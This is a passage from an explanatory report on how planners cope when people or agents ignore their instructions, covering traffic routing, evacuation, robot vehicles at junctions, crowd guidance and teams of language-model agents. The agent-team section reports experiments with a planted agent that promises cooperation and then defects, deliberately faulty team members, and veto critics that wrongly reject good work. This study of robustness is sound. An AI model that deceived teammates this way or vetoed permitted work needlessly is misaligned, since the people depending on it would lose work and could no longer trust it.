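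Tolls are politically fragile too. New York's governor suspended the city's congestion charge in June 2024, weeks before it was due to start. It began in January 2025 at $9 for most cars instead of the planned $15. So the toll drivers pay may differ from the one a planner calculates. Voluntary schemes like the one Hanna and colleagues propose avoid this political risk, but somebody has to fund the payments.

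People may also fail to see that a rule is in their interest. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. Kagel, Harstad and Levin found in laboratory experiments in the 1980s that people kept bidding more than that. In the crash example, a driver needs harder reasoning than this to trust the advice "long". A driver told "long" on a clear morning may hear from a colleague that the short road took half an hour, and conclude that the app is wrong or unfair.

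Drivers could learn from experience whether the advice is worth following. *Convergence in a Repeated Non-atomic Routing Game with Partial Signaling* (2022) considers drivers who follow recommendations until they have made enough trips to judge whether doing so is worthwhile. If the advice meets the obedience constraint, their experience will confirm that it is, and they will keep following it. Commuters could make enough trips to judge within a few months. Many people fleeing a wildfire are making the trip for the first time, so they have no such experience to draw on, and they are unlikely to be thinking about tokens in a digital wallet.

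## The case for training planners among people they do not control

Tolls, deposits and careful advice are all meant to raise the compliance rate c. Supporters of a fifth view, mostly machine learning researchers, treat c as given and change the planner instead. They think planners do badly among defectors because designers prepare them for full compliance. They argue that a planner trained among people it can't control should do better, even if it persuades no one to comply.

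Much of this work relies on *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, which trains several agents, such as simulated cars, robots or video game characters, together by trial, error and reward. In the standard cooperative version, one training program controls the whole team, which amounts to training with c = 1.

### What agents learn from copies of themselves

Two people who meet in a narrow corridor get past each other if each steps to their own right, and equally well if each steps to their own left. A pair that practices together will settle on one side and stop colliding. But if someone from a "right" pair meets someone from a "left" pair, they will collide however much each has practiced.

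Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in software in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*. They trained teams with five standard methods, then mixed members of separately trained teams. In one task, three predators chase a fleeing prey and score only when at least two reach it at once. The other tasks are small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with a maximum score of about 20. The table shows the scores of teams trained with MAPPO, one of the five methods.

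| Task | Teammates trained together | Mixed with agents trained by other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | 10.6 | 3.4 |
| Battle, 3 against 5 | 16.9 | 11.6 |
| Battle, 5 against 6 | 18.8 | 9.8 |
| Battle, 8 against 9 | 19.8 | 14.7 |
| Battle, 10 against 11 | 19.9 | 17.1 |

Most of the strangers in the three larger battles were skilled players in their own teams, so the lost points come mainly from mismatched habits. The table probably overstates how common the problem is, because the researchers chose tasks where mixing teams did real harm and dropped at least four where it didn't.

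*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) reports that agents trained jointly often work well together but do poorly with unfamiliar teammates. *Ad hoc teamwork* means cooperating with teammates one has not trained with and does not control. Researchers usually assume that all teammates share a goal and that any private aims they have don't conflict with it. This assumption excludes hostile defectors, as well as the driver at Pigou's fork, whose aim of getting home sooner conflicts with the plan.

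### Predicting who will comply

The simplest remedy is to keep the planner's existing method and add a forecast of how people will respond to their instructions. Suppose that, in Pigou's two-road example, drivers told to take the short road always do so, but only 80% of those told to take the long road obey. A planner who wants half the traffic on the long road should then tell 62.5% of drivers to take it, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

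Bang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance*, do this for a whole network and estimate the compliance probabilities from data:

1. They compute the system optimum with the fourth-power delay formula. For each road they multiply the optimal flow by the travel time, which gives the number of cars that should be on the road at any moment.
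2. They collect records of past recommendations and of whether each driver followed them. From these they fit a *random forest*, a large set of decision trees. Each tree sorts drivers by features such as origin, destination and route length, and reads off how often similar drivers complied. The forecast is the average over all the trees.
3. For each driver and each possible recommendation, they calculate the probability that the driver ends up on each route. The records show only whether a driver complied, so the model assumes that a driver who refuses is equally likely to take any of the other routes.
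4. They choose one recommendation per driver so that the expected number of cars on each road comes as close as possible to the target.

The method was tested in simulation on a grid of 16 junctions, with 1,200 vehicles an hour on each of 12 trips and 200 days of records. In 86% of cases, the forest correctly predicted whether a driver would comply. The table sets total travel time under full compliance at 100.

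| What the planner knows about compliance | Total travel time | Share of the gain that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone complies, and the planner knows it | 100.0 | all |
| Some refuse, and the planner knows the exact probabilities | 102.4 | 96.9% |
| Some refuse, and the planner has learned the probabilities | 102.5 | 96.8% |
| Some refuse, and the planner assumes that nobody does | 102.7 | 96.5% |
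| No recommendations, selfish drivers | 176.9 | none |

The learned model beats the planner that ignores noncompliance by only 0.2%. Bang and colleagues expect a larger advantage in more complex networks and among more varied drivers, but they haven't tested this. The small gap is unsurprising because small departures from an optimal route plan make it only slightly worse. The simulated drivers were also fairly cooperative, because the formula for their choices includes a penalty for leaving the recommended route.

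A wrong forecast can also do harm. The next table gives average travel times on Pigou's roads, in minutes, when drivers told to take the short road always comply and those told to take the long road comply at different rates.

| Share who really obey "long" | Planner assumes 100% | Planner assumes 80% | Planner assumes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45.0 | 45.9 | 60.0 |
| 80% | 45.6 | 45.0 | 50.4 |
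| 50% | 48.8 | 47.1 | 45.0 |

A planner that expects half the drivers to refuse tells everyone to take the long road. If they all obey, the short road is empty and the plan gains nothing. Overestimating compliance does less harm in this example, never adding more than four minutes. A planner with poor compliance data may therefore do better to assume that everyone will obey than to rely on a bad forecast.

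### Evacuees as constraints

Evacuees have stronger reasons than drivers to ignore a plan, particularly one that sends them past the nearest exit to a farther one. Mazumdar, Pal and colleagues (2020), in *BB_Evac*, point out that nearly all earlier evacuation planners assumed obedience. Their own planner represents a building as a network of places and passages with capacities and walking times, and locates people by their phones. A *behavior model* then states, for every schedule the planner might announce, what people could do instead and with what probability. The paper works out two such models:

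- **Delay.** People follow the schedule but start late, for example by two time steps with probability 0.4 and by five with probability 0.6.
- **Nearest exit.** People follow the schedule with some probability α, and otherwise take the shortest path to the nearest exit.

Both models fit into the optimization as constraints. For a delay of two steps, the number of people in each place at time t must equal the number the schedule put there at time t − 2. The planner then maximizes the expected number of people who are out by a deadline.

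The delay model changes the plan. With a deadline at step 10 and the delays above, the planner maximizes 0.4 times the number of people the schedule gets out by step 8 plus 0.6 times the number it gets out by step 5. It therefore chooses a schedule that empties the building quickly at the start over one that gets a few more people out at the end.

In the nearest-exit model as written, either everyone follows the schedule or everyone ignores it, and people who ignore it walk the same paths whatever the schedule was. The best schedule is therefore the same as for a crowd that always follows it, though fewer people are expected to survive. People who ignore the schedule also pass through overfull corridors without slowing down, so the model leaves out the crush at the nearest exit that a planner would most want to prevent.

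Finding the exact optimum can take too long to be useful in a fire. Mazumdar and colleagues tested their planner on an office building in Kolkata with about 3,000 employees and two exits, and on 840 computer-generated buildings. In many cases the exact method had not finished after two hours. Their faster method, BB_Evac, solves the problem piece by piece, working outward from the exits. Where the exact method did finish, BB_Evac often took only 10% to 20% as long, and its schedules evacuated roughly 80% to 90% as many people. Both methods use the behavior model, so this comparison doesn't show how many lives the model saves.

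The probabilities themselves were assumptions. The researchers wanted to estimate them from evacuation drills, but none of their employers would give permission.

### Training in mixed teams

The second remedy is to include the defectors in training. Wang and colleagues define a problem called *N-agent ad hoc teamwork*, in which the training program controls N of a team's M members and the others follow fixed behavior of their own. Both N and the types of the uncontrolled members change from one episode (one run of the task) to the next. The aim is to find a way for the controlled agents to act that earns the highest average reward over all these teams. In traffic terms, N/M is the compliance rate. The central planning takes place in training, though, and during an episode each controlled agent acts on what it sees, without instructions.

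A small game shows why training one good team player and copying it isn't enough. Three agents each pick 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one picks 1. Uncontrolled agents pick 1 with probability 1/3, which is the best they can do if they all act alike and independently.

| Controlled agents | Best possible chance of winning | How |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | one picks 1, the others pick 0 |
| 2 | 67% | one picks 1, the other picks 0 |
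| 1 | 44% | any choice does equally well |
| 0 | 44% | – |

In a three-agent game of 25 rounds worth three points each, one uncontrolled agent lowers the best possible average score by a third, to 50 points. An agent that trains alone with two uncontrolled agents learns nothing useful, because every choice wins equally often, and two copies of it have no way to divide the roles. When two such copies played with one uncontrolled agent, they earned 22.5 points on average. Agents that had trained in mixed teams earned 48.9 in the same test.

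The training method behind the second result is POAM, short for Policy Optimization with Agent Modelling. It works like this:

1. At the start of each episode, the program draws N at random between 1 and M − 1 and fills the other places from a stock of five pretrained teams.
2. Each controlled agent feeds everything it has seen and done so far into a network with a memory, which condenses it into a short list of numbers.
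3. Two other networks try to reconstruct from that list what every teammate is seeing and doing. Training penalizes their errors, so the list comes to describe how the teammates behave.
4. The agent chooses its next action from what it sees now and from the list.
5. A network called the *critic* estimates how much reward the team will still earn. If an action leads to more than the critic expected, training makes the agent more likely to repeat it.

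The critic learns from the experience of all team members, including those the program does not control, while the part that chooses actions learns only from the controlled agents. The uncontrolled agents are already competent when training starts, and including their data considerably improved results on the two tasks where the researchers checked.

To test what the description of teammates adds, Wang and colleagues compared POAM with the same training without steps 2 and 3. POAM reached higher final scores in the predator task and the two smaller battles. In the battles of eight against nine and ten against eleven, it learned faster, but its final scores were about the same. Both methods scored lower when paired with teams not used in training, but POAM kept a clear lead in the same three tasks.

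### Successors to POAM

In those experiments, the strangers came from a pool of teams that all pursued the same reward. *PACT* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) made the problem harder by putting two groups of strangers into the same team, each trained with different incentives, so that one might be aggressive and the other cautious. The method adds a training signal that makes descriptions of teammates more similar when they share a style and less similar when they don't. Another network models how the groups affect each other.

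The table shows results with groups whose style the controlled agents had never encountered. Results are scores for the predator task and win percentages for the battles.

| Task | Best agents trained only with their own team | Trained in mixed teams, no description of teammates | POAM | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | 2.1 | 6.5 | 10.1 | 12.8 |
| Battle, 3 against 4 | 3.6% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 13.2% |
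| Battle, 5 against 6 | 3.6% | 8.3% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| Battle, 8 against 9 | 45.9% | 44.3% | 47.7% | 51.8% |
| Battle, 10 against 11 | 63.3% | 49.7% | 60.3% | 66.8% |

Mixed training helps a lot in small teams, but results without it are terrible, and even agents trained with the best method lose almost nine in ten small battles. In the large battles, most differences are within the margin of error, which is about ten points either way for PACT. In the largest, agents that had trained only with their own team beat two of the three kinds trained among strangers. The three mixed-training methods also generally did worse when the two groups of strangers behaved less like each other.

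A critic exists only during training, so it can use information that the agents will not have later, but earlier methods gave it only what the controlled agents had seen and done. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (McAlinden, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) improves the critic by also giving it the histories of the uncontrolled teammates.

Their example shows why letting the critic see the uncontrolled agents can help. Two controlled and four uncontrolled agents each pick 0 or 1, and the team earns a point if all six match. In half of the episodes the uncontrolled agents mostly pick 0 (90% of the time each), and in the other half they mostly pick 1 (75% of the time each). The controlled pair currently picks 0 in 80% of rounds. A critic that can't see the others predicts 0.30 points per round in every episode, so when the pair picks 0 and wins, much of the credit it gets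 is due to the kind of episode it was in. A critic that can see the others predicts 0.52 points in the first kind of episode and 0.07 in the second, which removes most of that effect. Both critics give the right credit on average, but the variance of the estimate is 0.221 with the first and 0.124 with the second. With lower variance, the agents can learn from fewer episodes.

The extra information can also add noise. If the controlled pair picks 0 in only 20% of rounds, the better-informed critic predicts higher returns in the episodes where picking 0 does worst, and the variance of the credit for picking 0 rises from 0.221 to about 0.265. McAlinden and colleagues argue that such cases matter less because agents rarely take those actions, but they have not proved this.

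The better-informed critic was never worse in the experiments. In a grid-world version of the Stag Hunt, it gave higher scores with all four types of unfamiliar teammate, and the difference was statistically significant for three. In the battle of eight against nine, it raised POAM's scores by 0.5 to 1.0 points with all five types, but it made no significant difference to the scores of a second algorithm, built on a transformer.

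### Robot vehicles at junctions without lights

These results come from games. A separate group, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), applied a related kind of training to road traffic in *Learning to control and coordinate mixed traffic through robot vehicles*. They recreated real junctions in Colorado Springs in a simulator, using the city's traffic counts, and removed the traffic lights so that only robot vehicles kept order among the human drivers.

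A robot vehicle within 30 meters of the junction decides whether to stop or go based on its distance from the junction, the queues and waiting times in each direction, and which parts of the junction are occupied. A robot that stops also holds back the cars behind it, so it works as a traffic light for its lane. In training, the robot earns points for going in proportion to the average wait in its own direction, loses the same number for stopping, and gets a fixed penalty for moving into the path of other traffic. A hand-written rule also blocks any "go" decision that would cause a conflict, and training failed without it.

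The table compares waiting times with those under the signal program that the city actually runs. A minus sign means that drivers waited less.

| Share of robot vehicles | Junction I | Junction II | Junction III | Junction IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +15% | −42% | +41% | +16% |
| 60% | 0% | −49% | +3% | −8% |
| 70% | −26% | −49% | −3% | −10% |
| 80% | −33% | −52% | −13% | −44% |
| 100% | −42% | −53% | −22% | −67% |

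The learned system, in which robot vehicles replace traffic lights, worked at all four junctions only when robots made up at least 70% of traffic. At 50%, drivers were worse off at three of the four. The extended hybrid manager that Parks-Young and Sharon tested never did worse than modern signals because it kept them, a safeguard the learned system lacks.

The system needs far fewer robots to prevent a complete jam than to replace traffic lights well. With neither lights nor robots, traffic at junction I jammed at 200 vehicles an hour. When 5% of vehicles were robots, it kept moving at the real demand of about 700, though "moving" means only that the average speed stayed above one meter per second. In a simulated power cut with half the vehicles automated, the junctions stayed clear, while without robots junction I gridlocked within 15 minutes. The system is therefore a plausible backup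 for lights even at shares too low for it to replace them well.

Wang and colleagues also simulated robots that suddenly turned into ordinary cars, as they might if their software failed or their owners took the wheel. Waiting times stayed low at junction II. At the other three junctions they generally rose, though much more slowly than with no traffic control, unless robots made up 90% of vehicles.

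The robots did fairly well at junctions they had never seen. They matched the traffic lights at a four-way junction once they made up about 60% of the traffic, and beat the lights at a three-way junction once they made up 40%.

### A training procedure

Put together, these studies suggest a procedure that a designer could follow for almost any planner:

1. **Build a stock of defectors.** Write or train many types of uncontrolled participant, such as ones that take the fastest route, start late, act on old information or follow a neighbor. A designer who fears sabotage can add worst-case opponents. Set some types aside and never use them in training.
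2. **Draw a new mixture each episode.** Pick the compliance rate c at random, then pick a type for each defector. Include episodes with full compliance, which POAM's draws leave out, so that the planner also stays good at the easy case.
3. **Hide the draw from the planner.** It should see only what it would see in real use and work out the rest from behavior.
4. **Reward it for good predictions.** Alongside its main task, have the planner predict what each participant will do next.
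5. **Let the critic see everything.** It can have the true mixture and the defectors' full histories, because it isn't needed after training.
6. **Test on the types set aside.** Plot the degradation curve from c = 0 to c = 1, and compare it with having no plan and with a plan that assumes full compliance.

Drawing a new c each time teaches the planner to hedge. In the Pigou table above, suppose that the three true compliance rates are equally likely and the planner can't tell which one applies. Assuming 100% gives an average trip of 46.5 minutes, assuming 80% gives 46.0, and assuming 50% gives 51.8. A planner with only these options would learn to assume 80%. A planner that can identify the true rate gets 45 minutes every time, which is why step 3 matters.

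An agent can learn what type of participant it is dealing with from a few observations. Mirsky and colleagues describe the usual approach, in which the agent starts with a list of possible types and updates the probability of each as it observes behavior. Suppose half of all drivers accept a detour 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. After one refusal, the probability that a driver belongs to the first group falls from 50% to 11%, and after two it is below 2%. POAM's list of numbers serves a similar purpose without anyone having to name the types, which helps when people don't fall into neat categories.

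### When real people differ from the simulated ones

A planner trained this way is limited by the defectors it trains with, and most published tests use similar ones. Bang and colleagues trained and tested their compliance model on drivers from the same simulator. The unfamiliar teams used to test POAM came mostly from the same five training methods with different random starts. In one test the researchers held back two of the five methods, and POAM still generally beat the version without a description of teammates. That is better evidence, but the held-back agents were still software trained to win the same game. None of the studies in this section tested a trained planner with real people.

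Real people also respond to the planner, which a fixed set of defectors can't do. In the junction simulations, the human drivers follow a standard formula for keeping their distance from the car ahead. Wang, Li and colleagues warn that when robots are scarce, human drivers can change lanes to get around a stopped one, which can cause deadlock. Recorded driving data doesn't help much, because most of it shows ordinary traffic without robots.

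## Does the outcome depend on every participant? Teams of language-model agents

A plan that books cars through a junction fails if one car is in the wrong place, while a route plan needs only enough drivers on each road. Much of the disagreement about defectors comes from this difference, so it helps to ask whether a plan needs everyone to follow it or only enough people.

Researchers can easily study the question with teams of language-model agents, because they can swap in a faulty member and run the same task again, which isn't possible with rush-hour traffic. Each agent is a program built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It reads messages from the other agents, does its part of a task and sends messages back. In many teams the planner is an agent called the *orchestrator*, which splits up the task and assigns the pieces.

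The published results seem to conflict. In one experiment, a single defector cut cooperation from 77% to zero. In another, a team of seven answered most math questions correctly even though six of its members were bad.

### One broken promise

El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, had four different language models play the Stag Hunt. In each round, every agent broadcast one word and then chose to hunt stag or hare. Choosing stag earned an agent 10 points if all four chose it and nothing otherwise, while choosing hare always earned 3 points. Each trial lasted five rounds, and the agents could see what had happened in earlier rounds. Each condition had 20 trials.

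All four agents hunted stag in 77% of rounds. When El Mir and colleagues replaced one agent, picked at random in each trial, with a program that always broadcast "stag" but hunted hare, group cooperation fell to 0%.

That zero follows from the rules, because with one permanent hare hunter the group can never catch the stag, whatever the other three do. El Mir and colleagues acknowledge that the unanimity rule may exaggerate the harm. The other agents' choices are more informative, and the table shows how often they chose stag.

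| Round | No planted defector | Planted agent always defects | Planted agent defects half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| 2 | 91% | 43% | 62% |
| 3 | 86% | 43% | 50% |
| 4 | 86% | 27% | 48% |
| 5 | 85% | 38% | 48% |
| All rounds | 89% | 50% | 61% |

When the planted agent always defected, the other three agents still chose stag half the time. Those choices earned nothing, so the three averaged 1.5 points a round. They could have averaged 3 by never choosing stag.

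The betrayed agents mentioned the betrayal in their written reasoning, but the models reacted differently. Mixtral and DeepSeek mostly switched to hare for the rest of the trial, and agents of this type earned 2.42 points a round. Qwen and Llama mostly kept returning to stag, and agents of that type earned 0.45 points a round. After four rounds of betrayal, one Qwen agent wrote that the repeated friendly words might be a sign of growing trust.

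### How sure a hunter has to be

Suppose each of the other three agents hunts stag with probability c, independently of the others. Hunting hare pays 3 points for certain, and hunting stag pays 10c³ on average. Stag is therefore the better choice only if

c > ∛0.3 ≈ 0.67.

The threshold rises with the size of the group, to about 0.87 for ten hunters and 0.99 for a hundred. Below it, each agent does best by hunting hare, which gives the others even less reason to hunt stag. By round 2 of the trials with a constant defector, the other agents were choosing stag only 43% of the time. At that rate, the stag hunt would not have been worth joining even if the defector had started hunting stag.

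The half-time defector is a better test because the group could still have done well. If the other three had all kept hunting stag, they would have caught it in about half the rounds and averaged 5 points a round. Stag remained the better choice for each of them as long as the other two each complied with probability above √0.6, or about 0.77. Their cooperation dropped below that level by round 2. The group caught the stag in 12% of rounds, and the three earned 2.37 points a round, less than if they had hunted hare throughout. The planted agent alone would have prevented about half of the catches, and the other three's loss of confidence prevented most of the rest.

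Doubt can do similar damage without a planted defector. When El Mir and colleagues told agents that they could read only their neighbors' messages, group cooperation fell to 5%. When they hid the same messages without telling the agents, cooperation was 100%. The second version also withheld the number of players and the unseen players' past actions, so the agents had much less reason for doubt.

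### Members whom the others can overrule

Most work that people give to agent teams is not a stag hunt, because if one member writes a wrong answer, another may correct it. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one member of a team produce errors without telling the others. They tested six team designs on writing code, solving math problems, translating, and judging texts. The table shows the average loss on a scale from 0 to 100.

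| Structure | Who talks to whom | Loss with one faulty member |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | members discuss, and a higher-level agent oversees them | 5.5 points |
| Flat | members exchange messages as equals | 10.5 points |
| Linear | each member passes its work to the next | 23.7 points |

In the paper's conclusion, the losses for the hierarchical teams are larger, at 12.1% and 9.2% for the two ways of introducing errors, but these teams still rank as the most resilient.

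Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical teams' advantage to the top agent, which sees several members' versions of the same answer and can discard a bad one. However, the faulty member in those teams was always a subordinate, such as a debater, never the judge. Separate tests on flat and linear teams suggest that a faulty agent does more harm when it ranks higher. A two-agent coding team scored 29.3 when the agent writing the code was faulty and 25.3 when the agent giving it instructions was. A five-agent team scored 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager.

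In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested teams of seven agents with up to six "malicious" members. These were copies of a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, trying to answer correctly alongside the stronger GPT-4o-mini. On ten math questions chosen to separate the two models, teams with six weak members still got 70% to 90% right, depending on which agents could read each other's answers.

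The weak members weren't very bad at math, though. Before any discussion, between 63% and 71% of all the members' answers were correct. Even if the strong member never made a mistake, the weak ones must have been right at least 57% of the time, so a simple majority vote would often have worked.

On ten questions that called for safety judgements, only 23% to 34% of first answers were correct, and the structure of the team mattered far more. The team got 80% right when every agent could read every other agent's answer, but 10% when all messages passed through a weak member in the middle. In three other sparse layouts it got 20% or 30%. Each question is worth ten percentage points, so only the large differences mean much.

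Both studies used one faulty member or several weak ones. *ResMAS* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead gave every agent the same probability of answering at random in each round. The agents read some of the others' answers, revised their own, and then took a majority vote. The researchers measured accuracy at error rates from 0% to 100% and defined *resilience* as the area under the resulting curve divided by the accuracy without errors. A team whose accuracy fell in a straight line to zero at a 100% error rate would score 0.5.

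On hard math problems, the best designs scored between 0.81 and 0.86. Teams generally became more resilient as they gained members and links. Of two teams with the same number of agents and links, the one with a hierarchical layout did better than the one that ran everything through a center. Instructions telling each agent to examine the others' answers critically also helped.

### All, most or one

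These studies conflict much less when their tasks are grouped by how many members have to get it right. Good members can overrule bad ones if the team can check its answers, but nobody can make up for a member who doesn't act when the task requires everyone to act together.

The table shows the probability that a team of seven succeeds when each member independently does their part correctly with probability c. The "one is enough" column applies when somebody can reliably recognize a correct answer.

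| c | All seven needed | Majority needed | One is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 99.7% | almost 100% |
| 70% | 8% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 50% | 99% |
| 30% | 0.02% | 13% | 92% |

The Stag Hunt belongs in the first column, and the majority votes in *ResMAS* belong in the second. A second experiment by Zheng and colleagues comes close to the third. They trained a small classifier to estimate from a model's internal activity whether its answer was right, and gave more weight to answers with high estimates. In teams of seven small open models, only one first answer in seven was correct, yet the team got every question right in every layout. The method depends on the quality of these estimates. In another version, GPT models stated their own confidence instead, and the teams got only 20% to 40% of the safety questions right.

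In Huang and colleagues' results, one faulty member lowered teams' scores by 22.6 points on code but only 4.7 on translation, even though code is easy to check with tests. This is probably because one wrong line can make a whole program fail, as one defector can ruin a stag hunt, while one clumsy sentence barely lowers a translation's score.

A three-agent coding team scored 76.2 without faults and 43.3 with a faulty coder. Huang and colleagues then told the members to challenge one another's work and added an agent that reviewed every message. With these checks, the score rose to 75.0, which recovered 96% of the loss.

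The table also assumes that members err independently, but copies of the same model often don't. *ResMAS* made its errors random, so wrong answers were unlikely to match. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that groups of large models reach near-total consensus and correct almost no errors, while small models stay more independent. If that holds generally, adding copies of a stronger model may improve the team's first answers but not its ability to correct wrong ones.

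### What a central checker adds

If this explanation is right, an orchestrator that checks its workers should make a team far more tolerant of faults. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs, with the same tools and computing budget for each. Errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked separately and pooled their results, and 4.4-fold in teams with a central coordinator.

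*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) offers a simple model of this. Suppose that n workers each make an error with probability p, that the result fails if a single error survives, and that a central checker catches a share d of the errors. The result then fails with probability

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ.

In a simple model, workers err independently and the team fails if any error goes uncaught. With ten workers and a 5% error rate, the team fails 40% of the time without a checker and 12% of the time with one that catches three errors in four. If errors are rare, the 3.9-fold difference that Kim and colleagues measured corresponds to a checker that catches about 74% of them. Independent errors can't multiply the failure rate by more than the number of workers, so the model explains the 17.2-fold growth only if the team has at least 18 workers. In smaller teams, one error must have led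 to others.

A coordinator isn't worth having for every task. The best team did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits into separate pieces. On a planning game in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Kim and colleagues suggest that coordination used up computing budget the agents needed for reasoning.

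In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues at the company Isotopes AI (2026) describe a commercial system of more than 50 agents, in which specialized critics can veto a plan, a piece of code or a result. They report that the system catches over 90% of errors before a user sees them and adds 38.6% overhead.

Giving each critic a veto protects the team against faulty workers, but makes it depend on every critic. If four critics each wrongly reject 5% of good work, independently of one another, nearly a fifth of good work is rejected on the first attempt. Rejected work goes back for another try, so an overcautious critic mostly causes delays, but one that rejected everything would stop the team.

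### When the center fails

The whole team depends on one participant, the central agent, or orchestrator. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined failed tasks by hand in four orchestrated systems for research, coding, web browsing and document retrieval. They attributed 67.7% of the failures to the orchestrator and the rest to the workers. The orchestrator's share ranged from about 64% in the web-browsing system to 79% in the document system. Typical faults were losing track of the task, repeating steps and stopping too early.

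These shares probably make the orchestrator look worse than it is. Zhu and colleagues note that it can correct workers' mistakes up to a point, but each correction gives it more to keep track of, and a later breakdown is then recorded as the orchestrator's failure. All four systems also used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as the orchestrator. Still, the finding agrees with Huang and colleagues' smaller tests, in which a faulty task-giver did more harm than a faulty worker.

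Even a sound orchestrator can fail if it doesn't receive the information it needs. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (*When Messages Go Wrong*, 2026) introduced faults into the messages between agents, so that some arrived late, incomplete or not at all. Over more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, flat teams succeeded 53.0% of the time under these faults, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones.

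This ranks hierarchical teams last, whereas Huang and colleagues found them the most resilient. Nearly all the difference arose when an agent passed its evidence to the agent that verified it or made the decision. When such a message went missing, the success rate of flat teams was about 66 percentage points higher than that of the others, because the deciding agent could usually get the evidence another way. When the fault affected an earlier instruction or observation, the structures' success rates differed by less than one percentage point.

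The two studies therefore agree that redundancy protects a team. Huang and colleagues' judge could discard a bad answer because it had other versions to compare. The hierarchical teams in the newer study had no second route for the evidence, so losing one message could make the whole team fail. A better language model did little to make up for this. On a matched set of runs, switching to a flat structure rescued 19% to 27% of failures, while changing the model rescued less than 5%.

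A second route helps only if the team knows it needs one. About a fifth of the failures that the researchers could fully trace gave no immediate sign of a problem. That share was 76% for messages that arrived with part of their content missing.

In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a fault stays hidden. They had a Claude model work through a chain of calculations, each using the previous result, and introduced one fault at a time. They then ran the same calculations as a loan application passing through four roles, from intake officer to approval manager. The table shows how often the final answer was correct, with 30 runs per entry.

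| Fault | Plain arithmetic | Loan application |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| An instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| The shared information is wrong | 0% | 0% |
| Members' results conflict | 0% | 0% |
| A member acts too early | 0% | 0% |

When a tool failed openly, the agent did the sum by hand. Hidden faults spread to every later stage, so they did more damage in longer chains. A smaller and a larger Claude model performed similarly on the arithmetic, except that the larger one recovered from conflicting results in 10% of runs.

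Trying again didn't help with the hidden faults because the false information remained and caused the same error. Chen and colleagues also gave the team a trusted record to use in repairing its work. This appeared to contain the damage, but most of the benefit came from the record itself rather than the agents' ability to find the fault themselves.

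## Can the planner see deviations and re-plan? Simulated crowds

Hidden faults caused the agents in Chen and colleagues' loan test to fail, and planners that guide people have a similar difficulty. If a planner can't see that some people are ignoring its instructions, it continues as though everyone had obeyed, when it could have given the others different instructions. Much of the disagreement about defectors is therefore about how much a planner gains by watching and adjusting.

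Researchers have mostly studied this with simulated pedestrians, because a computer can run the same crowd again at a different compliance rate.

### A metro station with three corridors

*Guiding crowds when facing limited compliance* (Mayr and Köster, 2022) bases its simulation on Münchner Freiheit, a metro station in Munich where football fans change from the bus to the train for the stadium. Most fans take the shortest way down and get stuck there. The simulation simplifies the station to three straight corridors of equal width and different lengths. Four people arrive every second, and without guidance they all take the shortest corridor, which is about 50 meters long.

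The planner shows everyone in the entrance area the same recommended corridor and can change it every ten seconds. Each person follows the recommendation with probability c, and otherwise takes the short corridor. Mayr and Köster compared two ways of choosing what to recommend:

- **Rotating advice** names the short, medium and long corridors in turn, whatever the crowd does.
- **Emptiest-route advice** measures how crowded each corridor is and names the one with the most space.

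Only the planner that recommends the emptiest route can react to people who ignore its recommendations. Mayr and Köster simulated compliance rates from 0% to 100% in steps of 2.5 percentage points.

### How many people have to comply

A short calculation gives the compliance rate that each kind of advice needs. The arriving crowd amounts to 1.60 people per second for each meter of corridor width, but a corridor can pass only about 1.30. To prevent a jam, the planner must keep at least this share of people out of the short corridor:

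(1.60 − 1.30) / 1.60 ≈ 19%.

Rotating advice sends people away from the short corridor only two thirds of the time, so diverting the required 19% of people takes a compliance rate of at least 0.19 / (2/3), or about 28%. Emptiest-route advice never sends people to the short corridor while many are ignoring the planner, because that corridor is then the fullest. Everyone who complies takes another route, so a compliance rate of about 19% is enough.

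The simulation results matched this reasoning fairly well. The jam cleared at a compliance rate of about 30% under rotating advice and about 20% under emptiest-route advice. The table shows the predicted share of people in the short corridor. A jam forms when that share is above 81%.

| Compliance rate | Rotating advice | Emptiest-route advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 93% | 90% |
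| 20% | 87% | 80% |
| 30% | 80% | 70% |
| 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 100% | 33% | 33% |

Watching the crowd therefore lowers the required compliance rate by about a third. That rate depends heavily on the size of the crowd and just as much on the capacity figure. If a quarter more people arrived, the planner would have to divert 35% of them, and rotating advice would need 53% compliance. Mayr and Köster put the capacity figure between 1.30 and 1.54, and at the upper end the planner would need to divert only 4% of people. The 19% is therefore specific to this example, as they acknowledge, but the method would work for any set of parallel corridors.

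### Why full compliance was not best

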